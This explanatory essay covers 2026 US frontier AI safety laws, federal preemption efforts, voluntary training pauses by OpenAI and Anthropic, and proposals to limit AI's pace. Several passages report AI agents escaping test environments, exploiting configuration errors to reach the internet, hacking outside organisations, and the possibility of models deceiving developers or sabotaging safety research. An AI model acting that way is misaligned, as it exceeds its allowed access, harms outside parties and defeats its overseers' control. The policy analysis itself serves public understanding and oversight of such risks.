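California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

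All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

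Any frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model by the day of its release and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise its test results for each release. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but the New York act itself does not.

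California gives AI companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the companies to warn the proper authorities within 24 hours.

New York's legislature had passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The 2025 bill forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators would amend it. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article, omits the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*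 (2026) reports, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on safety frameworks and disclosure, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe, so a company that follows a weak safety plan could pass.

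| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who may stop a model | Removed or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | The Commission, within the EU market, since August 2026 | Not postponed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI in hiring, lending, regulated products and other listed areas | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight | National authorities, once the duties apply | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |
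| Colorado, 2024 act | Makers and users of AI for important decisions about people | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessments | No dedicated power | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Much the same, more narrowly defined | Notice, explanation within 30 days, human review | No dedicated power | Care, risk programme and assessments removed; starts January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, audits, reports in 72 hours | A court, at the attorney general's request | Vetoed in September 2024 |
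| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, release reports, incident reports in 15 days | No dedicated power | Leaves out SB 1047's release ban, shutdown ability and audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with reports in 72 hours and registration | No dedicated power | Release ban and higher fines removed; starts January 2027 |
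| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, with a yearly outside audit | No dedicated power | Framework and audits start in January 2028 |

### What the laws cost

Critics say that laws like these stifle development, especially when each state writes its own. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. At a debate in December 2026, he argued that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

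Supporters of the frontier laws reply that the size thresholds spare small companies, and a rough calculation bears this out for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold costs about $140 million, too much for a start-up to spend unintentionally. The European threshold is ten times lower, so reaching it costs about $14 million, which a well-funded young company could spend. Both costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually catch smaller developers unless lawmakers raise it.

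The revenue test also protects small companies, but it works poorly when a company grows fast. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below the threshold, so if these state laws had applied in 2025, it would not have counted as a large developer at any time that year, even though its sales grew nearly twelvefold. A laboratory with rich investors would escape the heavier duties for as long as it had no revenue. And a small model trained on a larger model's answers can gain many of that model's abilities while staying far below 10²⁶ operations, which was part of Newsom's worry.

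The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from CCIA, whose chief economist estimated that displacing them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of SB 53.

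Evidence suggests that complying with the frontier laws costs companies little. Latham & Watkins, whose clients would pay for compliance, expects that for more than a year, companies already prepared for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's. New York's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets a company include its disclosures in the technical report it would publish anyway. All three laws let developers publish their disclosures on the day of release, so none requires them to delay it.

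Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that California's SB 53 has held the company back. The law was in force throughout the nine months in which Anthropic's revenue rose to thirteen times the previous year's figure. Such growth could hide a small cost, but hardly a crippling one. The audits may cost more. Latham & Watkins warns that few firms have both formal auditing experience and AI safety expertise, so the first qualified auditors will be able to charge a great deal.

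In 2021, before anyone had to comply, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A large bank would hardly notice this cost, but a small supplier with thin margins might give up the product, as developers withdrew apps after the GDPR.

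The American frontier AI laws add little burden because they mostly require what careful companies already did, which is also a weakness. They may still be worthwhile if they hold less careful companies to the same practices, or stop a careful one from quietly abandoning them under pressure from rivals.

### Washington's attempts to displace state laws

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025, supporters of a single national standard added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

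President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right that the order can't cancel a state law by itself, since an executive order directs federal officials, but lawsuits and lost funding can still make a state reconsider its laws.

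In a February 2026 letter, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

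In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia, who signed, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is hardly an exaggeration given how fast AI capability has grown.

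Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three areas are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November, Trahan proposed replacing this bar with a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Her new version would also widen the duty to report incidents, and would make developers disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI, and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

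One national law would let companies follow a single set of deadlines, and a federal agency could hire more experts than a state office. But the patchwork of state laws is much less of a problem for frontier developers than for other companies. The state frontier laws share their definitions and thresholds, and New York and Illinois allow their regulators to accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also forbids its cities to regulate AI. Schruers's examples of conflict came mostly from laws on checking the ages of internet users. Companies that must comply with dozens of those laws have a fair complaint, but it is a weak reason to cancel three similar laws about catastrophes.

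A federal ceiling would also make it harder for states to learn from each other's laws. If Illinois' audits uncover dangers that California's self-reporting misses, other states can copy the audits, and if they prove useless, only Illinois has wasted the effort. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct later. A three-year freeze would leave corrections to Congress, which had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

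### Money in the elections

Technology investors and executives have also spent heavily to influence who writes the rules. The largest of their political funds, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a light national standard over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want safeguards on AI.

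The usual fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself, often against smaller rivals. Companies most obviously serve themselves by funding campaigns against regulation, but funding campaigns for it can serve them too. Anthropic already had its own safety framework, so a law that compels others to publish one places little extra burden on it. This doesn't make the law bad, but it is a reason to judge each clause by what it would do, regardless of who paid for the campaign.

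The spending has not produced a preemption statute so far. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a campaign against one legislator may discourage others from proposing strict laws, an effect that election results would not show.

### Preventing a catastrophe or reporting one

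The European chapter on the largest models is the only one of these laws in force that expressly lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market because of what it might do. SB 1047 would have gone further in one respect, since its ban applied from the start, without an official having to complete an evaluation first. Withdrawal alone may only delay a catastrophe, since the maker could wait six months and release the same model. It can avoid one if the maker has to reduce the risk before the model returns, which the Commission can require.

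Preventing a catastrophe takes more steps under the three American laws. Someone must notice a warning sign, the company must report it, and somebody with enough power must act. Suppose that half of all catastrophes would give a sign that qualifies as an incident under the law, that companies report 80% of those signs in time, and that a quarter of those reports lead someone to stop the model. The law would then prevent 10% of catastrophes. A regulator who could halt models might raise the last figure to three-quarters, and the law would then prevent 30%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on the final step, which the state laws leave largely to the companies.

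The definitions weaken the earlier steps too. The theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury, and the same is true of a loss of control. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a frontier model without triggering a report until someone was hurt. One kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt, and the clause covering it is the most likely to give a useful warning. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

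All three laws also make it an offence for a large developer to break its own published framework, so a company that has promised not to release a model above a certain level of danger would break the law by releasing one. But the company writes the promise itself and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company in a close race is likely to want to change its promise just when the promise would hold it back. The maximum fine for a first offence equals about twelve minutes of Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

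New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. This gives the state little power to stop a model, because the registration covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Hochul has said she is considering emergency shutdown switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). In Washington, the business group Leadership Now Project wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. As worded, the July version of the FRONTIER Act might not block a state from adopting such a power, because halting a model is not transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A company facing a halt would certainly argue that the Act does block it.

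Reporting can still lower the hazard indirectly. The quarterly summaries cover models in internal use, which rivals and the public can't see, and New York's new research centre will help the state review the companies' frameworks. If the disclosures convince developers that the danger is greater than they thought, the race models predict more restraint. The disclosures would also give legislators some of the knowledge that Collingridge said they lack early in a technology's development. Both effects will take time, as New York's first public report on incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. Until a state or Congress adds a power to halt a model, the company that built an American model will usually decide whether to stop it.

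## Pauses the AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their most advanced work in 2026, although no law required it and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether competing AI companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic gave reason to doubt that they can in February, when it withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

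### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained this promise, which applied regardless of what rivals did. The promise was voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time.

It did so on 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will still delay a dangerous model if it is clearly ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", which it doesn't define. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every close competitor can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic can't yet show the same. It promises no delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race models predict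 the most danger. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this had not happened yet. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models already existed. It also complained of an anti-regulatory climate, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers full protection against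 the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any promise has this flaw if its maker decides when it applies. The new policy still has the flaw, because Anthropic now decides whether it has a lead.

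Anthropic credits the old promise with better filters against requests for help with weapons, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Meta later made its own promise to stop in some circumstances. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted such promises back to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and demanded that they pause. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

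Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping the pledge. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. If that is right, Anthropic's longest known delay of the year began the same month it withdrew the pledge.

### OpenAI's pauses

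In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an internal test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei (2026) feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities in a more limited form. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after it disclosed the attack. Smaller training runs went ahead, and Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on products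 for customers continued.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. This is one of the few real figures for the burden of taking precautions. If skipping monitoring made a rival 1.2 times as fast, developers in Han and colleagues' short-race model would prefer safety but not choose it whenever the chance of disaster was between 17% and 72%. The true advantage is probably smaller, because computing power is not the only limit on a company's speed.

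OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger without strong safeguards. On 7 August it said that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It allowed Astra experiments to continue only once they met stricter security requirements, which meant pausing many of them. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), judged its safeguards sufficient and said it would release the model soon.

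In one of OpenAI's tests, with the normal safeguards off, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test. It also attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can't account for most of the improvement.

It also didn't make OpenAI's research systems secure. On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, the company began another pause because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause applied to research, so customers kept their existing products.

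OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some got out through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Finding those flaws was a good use of 11 days, but the summer's repairs had missed them. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

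OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had joined the pause and relied on public announcements would have gone three weeks without training while OpenAI trained. This delay is the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it gives companies a good reason not to join each other's pauses.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Halting the release was more expensive than delaying an experiment, because customers could have started paying for the model within weeks. OpenAI's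 recurring revenue was flat over the next two months, though nobody has shown that the halted release was the reason.

Rivals did not hold back their own models in response. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Anthropic's halt and its six-week delay

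On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of such models, and paused the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning for several weeks. It revealed the training pause only around the start of September, when most of the work had already resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause came at about the same time as OpenAI's, but each company was reacting to incidents involving its own models.

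On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models. It also put off the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

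Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over a hundred in all. Most of the race models leave out this kind of transfer. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing systems to make its models harder to steal. It also began barring each new frontier model from research on more capable successors for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait.

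He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers six weeks far too little. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

Even a short delay can be worthwhile, though. If the outside hazard is 1% a month, as in the invented example, a six-week delay by the whole industry would add about 0.015 to the accumulated hazard. To offset that, safety work would only have to make the remaining steps about 2% less dangerous. But Anthropic delayed alone, so its safety work could directly improve only its own models, unless rivals copied what it learned.

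Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But in its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could lead to a lawsuit, so some delay very probably happened.

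The prospect of losing six weeks didn't seem to deter investors. They had the prospectus before they put a record $81 billion into Anthropic's share offering, and the shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though much of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. A company that says it can't afford any pause at all should therefore have to explain why.

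OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a pause of its own. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how far AI could surpass humans, which would rise as safety methods improved.

### How much restraint competition allowed

Many people inside the companies wanted more than these separate decisions. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks". The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, said that the companies closest to automating AI research were warning that they weren't ready for it, yet felt "locked into a prisoners dilemma". In such a dilemma, each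 side has reason to race, though both would be better off if neither did.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that the danger was already great enough that it was rational for a company to stop alone, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Irving thinks the hazard has passed the upper cutoff, above which racing is no longer worthwhile even if a rival continues. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped all its frontier work for long, so they behaved more like companies in the middle case, which are afraid to slow down first.

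Meta argued instead that buyers already punish companies for unsafe products. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra partly fits this view, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the victims of the July attack weren't choosing whether to buy the model that attacked them, and customers can't punish an accident they never hear about. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed it only in September, after a newspaper asked.

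The federal government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. Whether the companies could legally agree among themselves to pause is also disputed.

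Amodei has more faith in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies soon become interested in that practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports this claim. But publishing a framework requires little of a company, while a pause gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. No company is known to have paused because another one did.

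AI companies were clearly able to hold back despite competitive pressure. They stopped valuable work while their rivals were close, and in two cases, the Mythos delay and the November one, they did so without being prompted by an attack from one of their own models. But the pauses were partial, and those with a known length lasted between 11 days and about four months, no longer than the usual gap between the leading American developers. Armstrong and his co-authors' model predicts much the same, because in it a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra may be an exception, because OpenAI gave no end date.

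A company can patch a research system or train a model to stay within its limits in a few months. But if Lifland is right that controlling much more capable AI will take many years, one company's lead won't last that long, and Anthropic's February policy lets it stop waiting once it loses its lead.

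## Proposals to limit the speed of AI development by law

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. A legal speed limit would take that decision away from them. It can work only if outsiders can tell whether a company is complying, and if the company fears the penalty more than falling behind competitors. The main proposals of late 2026 differ in whether officials would measure elapsed time, computing power, capability or risk.

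### Amodei's outline for a federal law

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under his plan, every frontier developer would first have embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws can take time.

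By 30 November he was outlining a law. Amodei offered five principles for it, which UA.News describes in some detail:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and publicly reports serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed independent organisation tests each model, and the regulator can ban the release of one that is too dangerous.
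- **Embedded evaluators.** The law makes every frontier developer admit them, much as supervisors work inside some banks.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much stronger new model may not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** Nobody may train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, and an agency sets the levels.

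These duties would start earlier than most duties in the state laws, which focus mainly on what a developer publishes by the day of release. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

The main sanction is the power to block an AI model. It would cover training as well as release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Han and colleagues' model suggests that this power could deter a company that a fine would not. In June, Amodei had wanted to limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

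Anthropic published a more detailed framework that month. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell, which are not subject to the heavier duties in the American state laws.

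Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter ones in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused carelessly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees on both points but would let Congress override state laws on lesser matters such as labelling AI-made content. Anthropic's position had looked less clear in October, when a draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws.

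### Making each new model wait

The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's outline. An agency could extend it well beyond 90 days, and narrow exceptions would allow safety and compliance work. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He fears a similar reaction in AI, in which each model builds a stronger one, which builds the next even faster. He says AI can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon. A Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

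In August, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, had proposed a much longer wait. Its proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group calls nine months a best guess.

Suppose each AI model does nearly all the work of building its successor, and faster AI cuts the building time from six months to one.

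| Wait before a model may help | Time per generation, if building takes 6 months | Time per generation, if building takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 month |
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | About 6.5 months | About 1.5 months |
| 90 days (upper end of Amodei's range) | About 9 months | About 4 months |
| 9 months (AI Futures) | 15 months | 10 months |

The 90-day wait lengthens a slow generation by half but makes a fast one four times as long. It therefore restrains companies most when self-improvement is fastest, without anyone having to predict when that will be. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow anyone down. However, people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait, so the actual delays would be shorter.

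AI Futures Project says the longer wait has two other advantages. The public would usually get a model before its maker could use it for research, which would give society time to react. The wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage safety research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The exception for safety work makes this harder, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches complains that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company itself decides which work counts as safety work. AI Futures would prefer to exempt safety work, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it.

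### Rationing computing power

Companies need computing power to improve their models, and auditors can measure it more easily than they can judge the purpose of an experiment. AI Futures' simplest proposal is to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. This would halt frontier training while letting companies earn money from capacity they often have to pay for anyway. AI Futures thinks the American government could impose such a rule with little preparation, but regards it as a stopgap because companies might stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

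A more lasting version would require companies to reserve at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the findings to its rivals.

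Publication has a disadvantage too. Companies don't want to reveal the designs of their best models, so they might run their published safety experiments on less relevant ones. AI Futures would let auditors approve some secrecy, and would begin with a safety share of about 5% while everyone learned how to run the system. Even then, it assumes in its forecasts that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power, doubling the share nominally left for capability work.

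The customer share also has a loophole, because an outside company could use a model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do. Embedded auditors would check this, though AI Futures thinks whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

Limiting companies to fixed shares of their computing power would not keep the speed of progress constant, because the total can grow. If a company's total grows tenfold, 5% of the new total equals half of the old total. Officials would need to measure capability directly and lower the shares if capability still rose too fast.

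### OpenAI's capability tiers

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability (roughly, whether people can see and understand what a model is doing). OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

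To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI would use a measure called perplexity alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Lower scores are better. The third column below converts the scores into the typical probability given to the right token, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

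| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last row but can't say what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written-out reasoning.

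Perplexity also reflects progress from better methods, which is a big advantage over rationing computing power. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. Companies could then build far stronger models with the same chips, and a limit on computing power alone would not stop them.

The main weakness is the difficulty of comparing scores between companies. The score depends on the text used for the test, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. The model that did groundbreaking mathematics is only 0.06 to 0.08 away from the range in which Pachocki expects unknown abilities. If using different test texts shifts the score by that much, a common limit is meaningless. Microsoft's AI chief has said that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's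 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An inspector could test every model on the same secret text, but OpenAI hasn't proposed one.

The score also does not reflect most of what companies do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki admits this, and it is a good reason to insist on the "other evaluations" OpenAI mentions.

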